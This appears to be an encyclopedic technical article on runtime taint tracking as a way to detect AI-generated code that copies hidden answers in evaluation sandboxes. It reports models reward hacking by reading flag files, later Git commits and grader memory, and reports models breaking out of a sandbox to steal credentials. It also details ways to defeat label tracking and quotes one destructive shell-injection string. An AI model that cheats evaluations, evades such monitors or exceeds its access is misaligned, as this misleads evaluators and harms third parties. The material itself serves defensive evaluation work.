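# Runtime taint tracking of AI-generated code in evaluation sandboxes

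## What runtime taint tracking is

Runtime taint tracking is a computer security technique for tracing where the data in a running program came from. Monitoring software marks chosen data, copies the mark to anything the program computes from it, and raises an alarm if marked data reaches a place where it does not belong. Security researchers mostly call the technique dynamic taint analysis, where "dynamic" means that the analysis happens while the program runs and "taint" is their usual word for the mark.

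Generated code is a program written by a language model and run without human review. To test the model, testers run this code in an evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment set up for scoring. A second program, the grader, scores the code using hidden tests and reference answers. If the generated code can reach the grader's files, it can read the answer and submit it, and the score then measures very little.

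### Four lines of code

Suppose a sandbox holds `answer.txt`, which contains the reference answer 48213, and `token.txt`, which contains an access token (a string that works like a password for an online service). The generated code has to solve a math problem and write its own answer to `submission.txt`.

It is impossible to tell from the submission alone whether the program solved anything, because a program that did the mathematics correctly and one that copied the file both write 48213. The only difference is how each program got the number, so the tracker has to record that.

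A *label*, or taint, is a mark on a piece of data, a process or a file that records which source influenced it. A *source* is a place where data receives a label. Both secret files are sources here, and data from them receives the labels ANSWER and TOKEN. A *sink* is a place where the tracker checks labels, such as the submission file or a network connection. Between source and sink, a *propagation rule* decides which labels the result of each operation receives. With L(x) for the set of labels on x, the basic rule is

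L(a op b) = L(a) ∪ L(b)

where "op" stands for any operation on two values, such as addition, and ∪ is set union. The result carries every label that either operand carried. A copy keeps the labels of the original, and a constant in the program text has none.

Now let the generated code be these four lines:

```
key = int(read("answer.txt"))
own = 50000
gap = own - key
write("submission.txt", own - gap)
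```

| Line | Value computed | Labels on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `key` = 48213 | {ANSWER}, from the source |
| 2 | `own` = 50000 | none |
| 3 | `gap` = 1787 | none ∪ {ANSWER} = {ANSWER} |
| 4 | `own - gap` = 48213 | none ∪ {ANSWER} = {ANSWER}; the sink raises an alarm |

A search of the program's memory for the digits 48213 would not flag `gap`, but the label survives the first subtraction and is still there after the second restores the original number. If the program had instead built a web address from `gap` and the access token, the address would carry {ANSWER, TOKEN}, and a check on the network connection could block it because of either label.

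The tracker keeps the labels in *shadow state*, memory beside the program's own data. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) formally describes this for a small model language. Every value is paired with its taint status, and two extra tables hold the status of each variable and each memory cell. A "taint policy" defines how taint enters, how it spreads, and what the tracker checks. In the paper's standard policy, taint is a single bit, and the result of an operation on two operands is tainted if either operand is. This is the union rule with only one label. According to the paper, the tables can also record which source the taint came from, as the example above requires.

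The same idea can be implemented in an ordinary programming language. *Tracking Information Flow*, a chapter of the online software-testing textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, defines a Python string type that carries a label. Slicing one character out of a labelled string produces another labelled string.

The testers need to release some labelled data. When the grader compares the submission with 48213, its verdict depends partly on the reference answer, so the union rule puts ANSWER on the verdict too. The testers still want to publish the score. *Declassification* is the authorised removal of a label for a purpose like this. The testers may declassify a score, but generated code has no authority to remove the label from the contents of `answer.txt`.

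### Why a result inherits everything

The union rule dates back at least to Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), which gives every storage object in a computer a security class and defines an operator that combines the classes of the inputs into the class of the result. In one version, a class is a set of properties, and the operator takes the union of the sets. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a mixture of medical and financial data may move only into objects that have both properties.

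She also argued that the rule can hardly be weaker. Suppose a policy let `a + b` flow into a variable `c` but not `a` alone. A program could set `b` to zero and compute the sum, and `c` would then hold the value of `a`. So a result must be at least as restricted as each of its operands. In the sandbox, `key + 0` has to keep the label of `key`.

Denning's operator ignores which function combined the values, which makes the rule simple to apply but sometimes wrong. The expression `key - key` equals zero whatever the file contains, yet the rule labels the result ANSWER. Newsome and Song encountered this problem in *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* (2005), because compiled programs often clear a processor register by XORing it with itself (the instruction `xor eax, eax`). Their tracker, TaintCheck, removes the taint after that instruction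 and after subtracting a register from itself, but not after longer sequences of instructions that always give the same result. Newsome and Song accepted the surplus taint in those cases and reported that it had caused no trouble.

### Where labels and influence come apart

The zero above is a case of *over-tainting*, which means labelling data that the source did not meaningfully influence. *Under-tainting* means failing to label data that the source did influence. In a sandbox, over-tainting can make a legitimate program look suspicious, and under-tainting lets a copied answer go undetected.

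Under-tainting has one especially important cause. All the influence in the four-line program travels by *direct flow*, that is, through copying or computing with a value. Influence can also travel by *indirect flow*, through a decision that depends on the value:

```
if key > 45000:
    hint = 1
else:
    hint = 0
```

Both 1 and 0 are constants from the program text, so the union rule gives `hint` no label. But anyone who reads `hint` learns which side of 45000 the reference answer is on, and seventeen well-chosen comparisons like this can identify any five-digit number. A tracker that applies only the union rule misses all of these leaks, and fixing it is hard because a single run takes only one of the two branches.

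The terminology varies in the literature. Denning called direct flows "explicit" and indirect flows "implicit". Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, kept those two words but used "direct" for a flow that takes one step and "indirect" for a flow that passes through an intermediate variable. In their usage, the path from `key` through `gap` to the submission is indirect, even though every step is a computation.

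A designer can often trade one error for the other but not eliminate both. Schwartz and colleagues discuss table lookups, where a program uses tainted data to choose a position in a table and then reads an untainted entry from it. If the entry stays untainted, an attacker can direct the program to any entry without setting off an alarm. If the entry inherits the taint of its position, ordinary software can set off false alarms. The network tool tcpdump, for instance, uses the first byte of each packet to look up the routine that prints it, so a policy that taints the entry and raises an alarm on tainted jumps would report an error on every non-trivial run.

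Over-tainting gets worse the longer a program runs. The basic rules add taint and never remove it, so more and more values become tainted, and an alarm late in the run is less informative. Schwartz and colleagues call this taint spread.

### The standard behind the labels

Labels approximate noninterference, the property that changing the secret does not change what an observer sees. The research institute SRI, whose Computer Science Laboratory developed the theory, defines it for two security domains. One domain does not interfere with the other if none of its actions can influence the outputs the other sees afterwards.

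Suppose someone replaces 48213 in the sandbox's `answer.txt` with 59102 and reruns the same generated code with everything else unchanged. A program that does the mathematics still writes 48213, while the four-line program writes 59102. The variable `hint` stays at 1 under this replacement, but it would drop to 0 if the file contained 12345, and noninterference has to hold for every possible replacement.

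By this standard, the union rule labels some values it shouldn't and misses others it should label. The result of `key - key` gets a label even though it never changes and so satisfies noninterference. The rule misses `hint`, whose value violates noninterference. A published score also violates it, since swapping the reference answer can turn a pass into a fail. Testers accept that violation on purpose, which is why they need declassification.

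### Permissions, program analysis and logs

Access control determines whether a program may open a file in the first place. If generated code has no need to read `answer.txt`, denying it permission is the simpler protection, and a tracker is at best a second line of defense. But file permissions no longer protect the data once a program has read it. Denning observed that most access control mechanisms control immediate access to an object and do not cover the paths information can take afterwards.

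Some systems of the 1970s extended access control to cover those paths. In the Case and MITRE systems, as Denning describes them, a process could read a file only if its clearance was high enough, and could write only to places at least as restricted as that clearance. This blocks both direct and indirect flows, but it treats every output as if it depended on every input. Generated code that needed the access token to download its data could never write an ordinary submission file, even if the token did not affect the answer. Tracking individual values avoids this problem but introduces the errors just described.

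Static analysis examines a program's text before it runs to determine whether any run could leak information. Denning and Denning designed such a check for a compiler. It covers branches that a given run would skip, and it does not slow the program down. However, it cannot be exact. In their example, a statement sets y to zero if some computation on x halts, so deciding whether information can flow from x to y would require solving the halting problem, which no general procedure can do. Their method therefore rejects any program whose text specifies a forbidden flow, even if that flow can never happen. For example, it rejects a program that copies a secret only if x is both zero and not zero. Runtime tracking, by contrast, follows what happens in one execution and gives testers no information about executions that did not take place.

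Activity logging records a process's external actions, such as opening `answer.txt` at 10:02 and writing `submission.txt` at 10:03. These logs are useful evidence and much easier to collect, but they don't record whether data from the first file reached the second. A program that opens every file in its directory to count the lines, discards the contents and then solves the problem properly can leave the same two entries as the four-line program. Labels on values can distinguish the two programs, provided the tracker follows the data all the way from one file to the other.

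### From Perl to the sandbox

Run-time labels go back at least to Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an abstract computer with a tag on each storage location, which Denning discussed in 1976. The word "taint" reached working programmers through the scripting language Perl. In November 1988, Perl's creator, Larry Wall, added "taint" checks in *perl 2.0 patch #16* for scripts that run with more privileges than the person who starts them. He put the checks in a separate copy of the interpreter so that other scripts would avoid their overhead. Newsome and Song brought tracking to whole compiled programs in 2005 with TaintCheck, which runs an unmodified program inside an emulator, taints data arriving from the network, and raises an alarm if that data is used, for example, as the address of the next instruction. Five years later, Schwartz and colleagues formalized taint tracking, complaining that researchers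 kept rediscovering the same limitations.

Perl's checks and TaintCheck both guard against hostile input, but an evaluation sandbox has to detect secrets leaving, so it can use the same labels only with different sinks. According to Perl's security manual, taint mode marks all file input as tainted but does not check what a script passes to `print`. A Perl version of the four-line program could therefore read the reference answer and print it into the submission file without triggering a check.

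The other difference is whom the operator trusts. In their manual, Perl's developers recommend taint mode to programmers who trust their own code but not its users. For code from an untrusted author, they recommend a module that confines the code to a compartment and traps its system operations. Generated code belongs to the second case. Tracking it is more like malware analysis, where the analyst also runs untrusted code to see where the data goes. Schwartz and colleagues list malware analysis among the established uses of taint tracking.

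## Which data to label and which outputs to check

A tracker follows only labelled data, so before a run starts, the testers have to decide what counts as a source or a sink, and which labels must not reach which sinks.

Past tests are the best guide to which data to label, because they show what models have already read. Most recorded cases involve *agents*, language models that write a command, have the sandbox run it, and read the output before writing the next one. Each command is generated code, even if it is only one line of shell.

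### Flag files and task files

Capture-the-flag challenges test hacking skills by having the contestant break into a prepared system and retrieve a secret string, the flag. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from seven providers on 23 such challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark. Each model tried every challenge once under each of three prompts. The first prompt had no rule about cheating, the second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, and the third threatened automatic failure and listed forbidden actions. A language model audited all 1,518 transcripts, a pattern matcher scanned them for signs such as flag-file reads, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements. The researchers excluded one model's run under the second prompt because it had taken no actions, leaving 1,495 transcripts for analysis.

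When no rule forbade cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved it, and 21 of the 22 models cheated. Under the harshest prompt, the count fell to 11 of 185 passes.

These rates are much higher than earlier ones. Hamin and Edelman reported a cheating rate of 0.3% on Cybench in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, based on logs from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. But they described their figure as a lower bound, and it covers only successful cheating, mostly by older models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it.

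The 37.1% needs careful interpretation when applied to taint tracking, because Kouremetis and colleagues judged web searches by their intent. If a model looked for a published solution, found nothing and then solved the challenge properly, its pass still counts as cheated. Most of the cheating also did not involve files in the sandbox. Of the 167 attempts that involved cheating under the first prompt, 161 included web search and only 15 included what they call infrastructure probing, which covers flag files, container metadata and task files such as `solution.sh`.

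Under the harshest prompt, web cheating fell to 25 attempts while probing rose to 20, and seven models that had not probed before began to. The prompt may have diverted cheating from the web to the sandbox, or it may have shown the models where to look by explicitly naming flag files, metadata and environment variables. The study has no condition that would separate these explanations. Either way, a sandbox without web access still needs labels on its local files.

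The researchers also had to exclude some flag reads. In these challenges, the agent is supposed to obtain the flag by exploiting a weakness in the challenge server. A command that reads `/flag` is therefore legitimate on that server but cheating in the agent's own sandbox, even if it returns the same string in both places. A search for the flag's text could not distinguish the two cases. A taint tracker can, because each label belongs to a particular copy of the data, so the tracker can label the local flag file and leave the server's reply unlabeled.

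### Repository history

Git, the most common version-control system, stores each recorded version of a project as a *commit*. Benchmarks in the SWE-bench family ask an agent to fix a bug that the project's developers have already fixed, so the sandbox should contain the project only as it stood before the fix.

During one training run at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, traced the jump to later commits left in the sandbox images. In their published transcript, the agent searched the commit messages on every branch for a name from the task, found the commit with the fix, and displayed the changed lines. After the company removed the later commits, agents tried to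 download the project from GitHub. Once GitHub was blocked, they tried package registries (public servers for software libraries) and web archives, but these attempts sometimes failed.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured both routes for Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. An auditing agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without seeing which runs had passed. It classified 57% of them as copying the fix from the public web and 9% as taking it from Git history. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted the internet, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a result that doesn't depend on the auditing agent's judgment.

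A label on the whole `.git` folder would be too coarse, because reading old commits is a normal way to understand a program and only commits later than the starting one can contain the fix. Git also packs many commits into one compressed file, so the tracker can't separate them by file name. It has to attach the label when Git outputs a particular commit, and the label should include the commit's identifier. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes runs in which Claude Opus 4 opened later commits but never the one with the official solution. A single label for all later commits would make those runs look like copied fixes.

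### Values the grader has already computed

The reference answer may exist only in memory. In June 2025, METR, an organization that tests how well AI models work on their own, described such a case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, and the scorer compared the routine's output with a result it had computed beforehand. The scorer and the routine ran in the same Python process. Python lets a program inspect the call stack, a list of the functions currently running and their local variables. o3's routine used the stack to find the precomputed result among the scorer's variables and returned it.

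A list of secret files would not have helped here, because the routine read no file. The testers would have had to label the reference result when the scorer computed it. Tracking it after that would have been easy in principle, because o3's routine passed the value along unchanged and a copy keeps its label.

METR found reward hacking, its term for all such cheating, in 0.7% of o3's runs on its general task suite. The rate was more than 43 times higher on a set of research-engineering tasks, where o3 cheated in every run of one task. METR suggests this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function on those tasks. The counts also include runs where o3 tampered with the scoring code, so they overstate how often it took an answer.

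### Metadata, environment variables and credentials

A program can obtain some secrets without reading a file the testers supplied. An environment variable is a named string that a process receives when it starts and normally passes on to the processes it launches. Cloud machines can request their configuration, sometimes including temporary credentials, from a metadata service at a fixed internal address. Kouremetis and colleagues used a pattern matcher that looked for access to environment variables and the metadata service, as well as reads of task files.

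Doan and Anderson reported in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and entered the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face in search of test answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorized access to internal datasets and several service credentials. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

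A tracker inside the sandbox could not have labelled Hugging Face's credentials, because they were on another company's machines. The testers can label the credentials they put into the sandbox and, if the tracker also covers the host machine, those stored on the host.

The inventory then looks like this:

| Source | Where the tracker attaches the label |
|---|---|
| Reference answers, flag files, solution scripts | On the data, when a program reads the file |
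| Values computed by the grader | On the value, when the grader computes it |
| Repository history | On each commit later than the starting one, when Git outputs it |
| Environment variables | On the secret strings, when the process starts |
| Container metadata | On the reply from the metadata service |
| Credential stores | On the data read from the file or returned by the service |
| Web pages and downloaded packages | On the network reply, with the name of the server |

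### The outputs to check

The four-line program wrote its answer to a submission file, which is the simplest sink. When the run ends, the tracker checks the labels on the file's contents.

That check is not enough if the submission is a program. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, gives the agent a folder with a problem statement, a solution template, some of the test cases and a script that runs them. One way to cheat is to submit a solution that opens the test-case file when it runs. This submission contains the file's name but no secret, so the check on the submission file finds nothing. The program reads the expected output only during scoring, so the tracker has to keep running while the grader calls the submission and check the *return value*. The return value is also the sink in the o3 case.

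*Standard output*, the text a program prints, matters because an agent reads it. In one transcript from NIST, GPT-5 ran a command that downloaded a published solution and searched it for text in the flag format. The command printed the flag, and the model submitted it in its next turn. The model itself repeated the flag, rather than a program passing it along, so labels on program values could not follow it. Standard output is therefore the last place where the tracker can catch the secret.

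Some evaluators try to reconstruct this step afterwards. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that uses the reference answer to identify the answer values in an agent's output. The method then searches for each value in the output of commands the agent ran, the inputs it read, and the text it typed. If a value never appears in command output, the method has to determine whether the agent typed it or a script produced it during the run. The method's weakest verdicts are based only on the absence of a trace.

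Testers can hold a submission for inspection, but they cannot recall data sent over the *network*, so the tracker must check the labels before any data leaves the machine. This applies to web addresses and name lookups as well as uploaded files, since any of them can contain a secret.

*Files that outlive the run* are easy to overlook, including shared caches, mounted folders, and anything written to a service that other runs can reach. On July 19, according to Axios, a model in one OpenAI test run found signing-key material that earlier agent activity had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. A check that stopped at the first run's submission would have missed this. Processes can also outlive the agent's turn. Before grading, the evaluation setup in *sudo L7* (2026) stops any that the agent left running.

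### Matching labels to forbidden sinks

One list of secrets and one list of outputs would give a crude rule, that no secret may reach any output. That rule is too strict for an access token, which a program has to send somewhere to use at all. A policy therefore assigns each label its own set of forbidden sinks. Write F(ℓ) for the sinks forbidden to label ℓ, and L(v), as before, for the labels on a value v. When v reaches a sink s, the tracker raises an alarm if

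some label ℓ in L(v) has s in F(ℓ).

A policy for the example sandbox, extended with some public tests, a project history and access to the web, could look like this:

| Label | Submission or return value | Standard output | Network | Files that outlive the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSWER (reference answers, hidden expected outputs) | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| FUTURE (later commits) | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
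| PUBLIC (expected outputs of public tests) | forbidden | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| TOKEN (access token) | forbidden | forbidden | its own service only | forbidden |
| WEB (downloaded data) | record | permitted | permitted | permitted |

The tracker checks each label separately, so a value with several labels must satisfy the rule for every label. For example, the web address built from `gap` and the token carries both ANSWER and TOKEN. If the program sends that address to the token's own service, the tracker raises an alarm because the rules allow TOKEN to go there but not ANSWER.

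"Record" means that the tracker notes the flow and lets the run continue. Web data needs this milder treatment because its use is often legitimate. In one of the runs that Adams and colleagues reviewed, the agent was working on a graphics task and found a small published program that solved a similar problem. The program had inspired the benchmark task but was not a direct copy of it, and the evaluators concluded that they could not dismiss the agent's search as cheating outright. (Whether reading something amounts to cheating is a separate question from where the data went.)

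The sinks in the table are in different parts of the system. A modified Python interpreter can check a return value, while the operating system's kernel is better suited to blocking a network connection, whatever language the program uses.

### Public tests, error messages and single-service tokens

Testers sometimes have to label part of a file instead of the whole file, as with tests that the agent may read. A test case pairs an input with an expected output. The submission has to compute its result from the input, so under the union rule a correct result inherits any label on the input. If the testers labelled the whole test file PUBLIC and forbade that label in return values, every correct program would set off the alarm. They therefore have to label only the expected outputs. In hidden tests, they likewise have to label only the expected outputs, using the label ANSWER.

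Even then, the PUBLIC rule catches a submission that reads expected outputs from the file at run time, but not a model that reads them on the screen, as the policy permits, and types them into its solution as constants. *EvilGenie* checks for this by holding back a random 30% of the original test cases, up to ten, without the agent's knowledge. A solution that only repeats the visible outputs should fail those tests.

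Suppose a hidden test fails and the test script prints "expected 48213, got 48210". The message contains the reference answer, so it has the label ANSWER, and writing it to standard output, a forbidden sink, raises an alarm. The alarm is correct, but the generated code did nothing wrong, because the grader's script printed the secret. An alarm should therefore record which program wrote the data as well as where the data came from. The testers can change the script to print only "failed" and declassify that word. If the test is public, the full message is harmless and the policy permits it.

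The answer to a test can also be an error message. In one run that Jain describes, the agent obtained hidden test files and wrote the exact exception message the tests expected into its solution. Testers who labelled only numerical answers would have missed this message.

The policy has to name the service that may receive the access token, because "the network" is too broad a sink, and the tracker has to check which machine is at the other end of the connection. Because the service may accept uploads, permission to send it the token must not extend to other data. The service may also be a source. NIST describes runs in which o3 used a package manager to install a newer version of the library it was supposed to repair, and then read the source code. Adams and colleagues had difficulty blocking GitHub because setting up the agent and running the tests both required software from there. A tracker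 can leave such a service open for installation and label what comes back WEB.

The reply does not inherit the TOKEN label, because the tracker cannot follow data through the remote server. The program can therefore still use the downloaded data in its submission. However, if the server repeats the request in its reply, the token comes back without its label.

### Sources that nobody listed

CAISI's analysts discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a task configuration file that nobody would have put on a list of secrets. According to NIST, someone had included the flag by accident, and the file was technically accessible in the environment.

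Data from an unlisted file starts with no labels. A computed value takes the union of its inputs' labels, so anything the program computes only from that data is also unlabelled. At the sink, there is no label to compare with the policy, so the tracker raises no alarm and the log looks exactly like that of an honest run.

Known sources can also go unlisted. The leftover Git history that Poolside found in 2026 had been publicly known since 2025, when someone reported it to the benchmark's maintainers.

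*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) describes a system that depends on such a list. The system runs agents on machine-learning tasks and sorts the files by path into training data, validation data, test data and known leaks. It logs each file access with the file's category, and can also refuse access to the test and leak files. It does not apply the category to values computed from a file, so it records that a script read the test labels but not where the labels went. Scripted attacks obtained the forbidden data in every episode where the system allowed access and in none where it refused. Unscripted agents made no logged attempt to read the data, but this result has limited weight because both models were small by current standards, and Atinafu and Cohen note that their logging can miss files opened by a subprocess (a second program that the first one starts).

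One remedy is for the testers to list what the program may use freely, such as the problem statement, the test inputs and the standard libraries, and have the tracker label everything else UNKNOWN. The tracker then flags an accidental leak at the sink, but it also flags every harmless configuration file that influences the result, and the testers have to review those alarms by hand.

They can also look for leaks before the run. *BenchShield* (2026) distinguishes between a task leaving open a route to an undeserved score and an agent using that route, and it tests whether static analysis of the task package can find the open routes. A much simpler check is to search the sandbox image for the reference answer. In the CAISI case, this would have found the flag if the configuration file stored it as plain text. It would not find an answer inside a compressed Git file, or one that the grader had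 yet to compute.

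## Strings and bytes that carry their own labels

Once the testers have chosen their sources and sinks, they need a way to carry labels from one to the other. The lightest method stores each label inside the value it describes. A library of a few hundred lines can do this without changing the Python interpreter, the program that executes Python code.

This technique works because a Python string is an object of the class `str`, which supplies its operations, or methods, such as `upper()` for converting to capitals. A library can define a subclass that inherits from `str`, add a field for the label, and override the methods so that each returns a labelled result. The program can then use the new strings almost anywhere it would use ordinary ones. The same technique works for `bytes`, Python's type for raw data.

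### One label per string

The labelled string type in The Fuzzing Book is called `tstr`. Suppose the testers replace the function that reads `answer.txt` with one that returns `tstr("48213", taint="ANSWER")`. When the program calls `upper()` on a string like this, the overridden method does the equivalent of

```
plain = str.upper(self)
return tstr(plain, taint=self.taint)
```

Each wrapper calls the original method, then attaches the old label to the result. A helper function generates 26 of these wrappers, for operations such as slicing, repetition, stripping and replacement.

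`tstr` also defines a `__radd__` method for additions such as `"x=" + secret`, where the string on the left is an ordinary one with no code for labels. Python lets the right-hand operand's `__radd__` handle the addition, so the result keeps the label.

When `tstr` joins two labeled strings, it breaks the union rule by keeping only the label of the left-hand string. In the example sandbox, `token + answer` would carry only TOKEN, and the network check would allow the reference answer to be sent to the token's own service. The Fuzzing Book points out the conflict and suggests keeping the more secret label. That works for a simple scale from public to secret, but ANSWER and TOKEN have different forbidden sinks, so the tracker has to keep both labels.

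Whole-string labels also over-taint. In one of the book's examples, a toy server places the user's message at the front of a block of secret memory and returns as many characters as the user asks for. A user who sends "hello" and asks for five characters gets back only "hello", yet `tstr` marks the reply SECRET. The server joined the message and the memory into one string, so the whole string became secret and every slice of it inherited the label.

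### One origin per character

The book's second type, `ostr`, adds a list with one number per character, recording where that character came from. If the testers number the reference answer from 100, its five digits have the origins 100 to 104. A character from an ordinary string gets −1. Slicing a string slices its list, and adding two strings joins their lists.

With `ostr`, every character in the five-character reply has the origin −1, so the check lets it through. In an example where the secret starts at 1000, a user who asks for 32 characters gets "hello" followed by 27 characters with origins 1005 to 1031, which show exactly which part of the memory leaked.

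Here is how the two types handle the reference answer, with `secret` holding the text 48213:

| Expression | Result | Label with `tstr` | Origins with `ostr` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `secret[0:3]` | `482` | ANSWER | 100, 101, 102 |
| `"x=" + secret[0:3]` | `x=482` | ANSWER | −1, −1, 100, 101, 102 |
| `("x=" + secret[0:3])[0:2]` | `x=` | ANSWER | −1, −1 |
| `"got %s" % secret[0:3]` | `got 482` | ANSWER | −1, −1, −1, −1, 100, 101, 102 |
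| `"".join([secret[0:3], secret[3:5]])` | `48213` | none | none |

The `tstr` column shows that the first four results have some connection to the answer file. The `ostr` column also shows which digits the program copied and that the third result contains nothing from the file. Both types fail to flag the last result, although it is the only one that reproduces the whole answer.

An `ostr` numbers its characters from 0 unless the program specifies otherwise, so testers can't use origins to tell apart two secrets with default numbering. Even a labelled comma with default numbering has the same origin as the first character of either secret. Testers therefore have to give each source its own range of numbers.

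An `ostr` character can also have only one origin. The book mentions richer schemes for results such as checksums, where one character depends on many others, but it doesn't implement them. Per-character origins work for text that a program copies and rearranges, but not for a number like `gap`, because no digit of 1787 comes from a particular digit of 48213.

### Labels on numbers

Conti and Russo's *A Taint Mode for Python via a Library* (2010) extends the method to other built-in types. A function in their library takes a class and a list of its methods and generates a labelled subclass. They use it to produce labelled strings, Unicode text, integers and floating-point numbers in about 300 lines of code.

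Each labelled value holds a set of tags, and an overridden method applies the union rule to the object and the method's arguments. So once `key` is a labelled integer, the results of both subtractions in the four-line program are labelled too. Using one wrapper for every method makes the tracking less precise, because the wrapper doesn't record which part of the result came from which argument. Conti and Russo concede that per-character trackers for the web language PHP are more precise, but the designers of those trackers had to work out the behavior of individual functions by hand.

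The library's original purpose was to protect web applications from hostile input. In the paper's example, a program emails users their files by building a shell command from an address and a file name. An attacker who enters `/etc/passwd ; rm -rf /` as the file name receives the list of user accounts and then deletes the server's files. To prevent this, the programmer labels both inputs and declares the function that runs shell commands as a sink. The programmer also declares two *sanitizers*, functions that make input safe and remove a label from it. If the input reaches the shell without passing through them, the library raises an alarm.

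The library's default tags stand for kinds of web attack, but testers could supply their own:

```
secret = taint(read("answer.txt"), "ANSWER")
write  = ssink("ANSWER")(write)
score  = cleaner("ANSWER")(score)
```

The first line labels the file's contents. The second replaces `write` with a version that checks its arguments for the tag before writing. The third replaces the scoring function with a version that removes the tag from its result, which in a sandbox is declassification. Another declaration, `untrusted`, labels everything a function returns, and `untrusted_args` labels chosen arguments of a function that an outside framework calls.

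In a sandbox, the default warning would leak the reference answer to an agent reading standard output. According to the library's source code (*Taint Mode for Python via a Library*, 2010), a sink that receives tagged data prints a warning that includes the tagged value, then runs anyway. Testers can supply a different warning function and switch on blocking.

Sanitizers can also clear pieces of text that are unsafe once joined. A declassifier that removes the ANSWER tag from any text that doesn't contain 48213 would clear both "482" and "13", and the program could then join them without restoring the tag. Bello and Russo (2012), in *Towards a Taint Mode for Cloud Computing Web Applications*, found the same weakness in a web filter that strips formatting tags from text but misses a formatting tag that arrives in two halves. Their library records which sanitizers each string has passed through.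 When the program combines two strings, the library keeps a sanitizer on the result's record only if both strings have passed through it and the programmer has declared it safe for combined text. Under this rule, the reassembled answer would need a fresh check.

Conti and Russo's library also leaves some values unlabelled by design. It labels the elements of a list but not the list itself, so a program could encode a secret number as the list's length. It can't label Booleans (true or false values), because Python doesn't allow subclasses of `bool`. The grader's verdict is therefore unlabelled, even though nobody has declassified it. Conti and Russo consider the lack of Boolean labels a small loss because programs mostly use Booleans to choose between branches, and the library ignores indirect flows anyway.

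### How ordinary code drops the labels

The example in the last row of the table fails because Python looks up a method on the object before the dot. In `"".join(pieces)`, that object is an ordinary empty string, so Python runs the original `join`, which is compiled C code that copies the characters into a new ordinary string without calling the labelled pieces' methods.

ddworken's *taint* (2017), an unfinished experiment that checks labels in Python code before it runs, documents the same limitation. Its README lists the known ways of bypassing the tracking, from most to least likely to happen by accident, and `str.join` comes first. That order is one developer's judgment rather than a measurement, but it is plausible, since joining a list of pieces is the usual way to build a long string in Python.

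A labelled separator doesn't solve the problem for `tstr`, because the result takes the separator's label and ignores the labels of the pieces. The `join` method of `ostr` collects the origins from every piece, but only if the program calls `ostr("").join(pieces)`, and there is no reason to expect generated code to do that.

String formatting can lose the label just as easily. The expression `"got %s" % secret` keeps it because the labelled string is itself an operand, and Python tries its class's `%` method first. With two values, as in `"%s %s" % (name, secret)`, the right-hand operand is an ordinary tuple, so the label is lost.

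Modern Python programs mostly use f-strings, such as `f"got {secret}"`. According to *PEP 0498*, the proposal that introduced them, Python formats each expression through the `__format__` method. `tstr` overrides this method, but the interpreter's C code then joins the formatted piece to the surrounding text and produces an ordinary string.

Libraries can recover some of this information if the program is written to support them. *fvalues* provides a string type that stores the parts of an f-string, but to find them it has to detect the call that created the string and parse the program's source code. Python 3.14 has a cleaner alternative, template strings, which give access to the fixed and inserted parts before they are combined, according to Python's *string.templatelib* documentation. A library could read the labels at that point. Neither approach helps with a program that uses plain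 f-strings.

Overriding only a few basic methods doesn't work either. According to the documentation of PyPy, an alternative to the standard interpreter CPython, CPython has no official rule for when built-in code calls an overridden method, but as an approximation, a built-in method never calls the overridden methods of its own object. Each method therefore needs its own override. For example, overriding slicing to keep labels doesn't make `split` keep them, even though splitting is a kind of slicing.

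It is easy to miss a method that needs a wrapper. The 26 wrappers for `tstr` cover methods that return a string, but `split` returns a list. If `answer.txt` contained `answer=48213`, the program could call `split("=")` and receive the answer as an ordinary string. `ostr` handles `split` correctly but mishandles some other methods. For example, its `lower()` keeps the origins, but `casefold()`, which also produces lowercase text, drops them.

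The labels also disappear when a program converts text to numbers and back. The Fuzzing Book demonstrates this with a loop that turns each character into its numeric code with `ord` and back with `chr`. The new string has the same characters but no label. Conti and Russo preserve labels through this conversion by wrapping `ord` and `chr`. They also wrap `len`, so the length of a labelled string is a labelled integer.

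The four-line program begins with `key = int(read("answer.txt"))`. The testers didn't wrap `int`, so that call returns an ordinary integer and the label is lost before the first subtraction. They could wrap `int` in the same way, but `int` would then name a function instead of a type, and any program that checks `isinstance(x, int)` would crash. The later call `str(own - gap)` would also drop the label, because the library doesn't modify the conversion to text.

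Some built-in objects are harder to wrap, because the library can't see inside them. Bello and Russo describe a text buffer implemented in C. A program writes a labelled string into it, reads the contents back, and gets an ordinary string. Their remedy puts a wrapper around the whole buffer, and after one labelled write the wrapper labels everything that comes out. This includes a setting that controls spacing in printed output and has nothing to do with the text. (Compiled libraries from other developers raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.)

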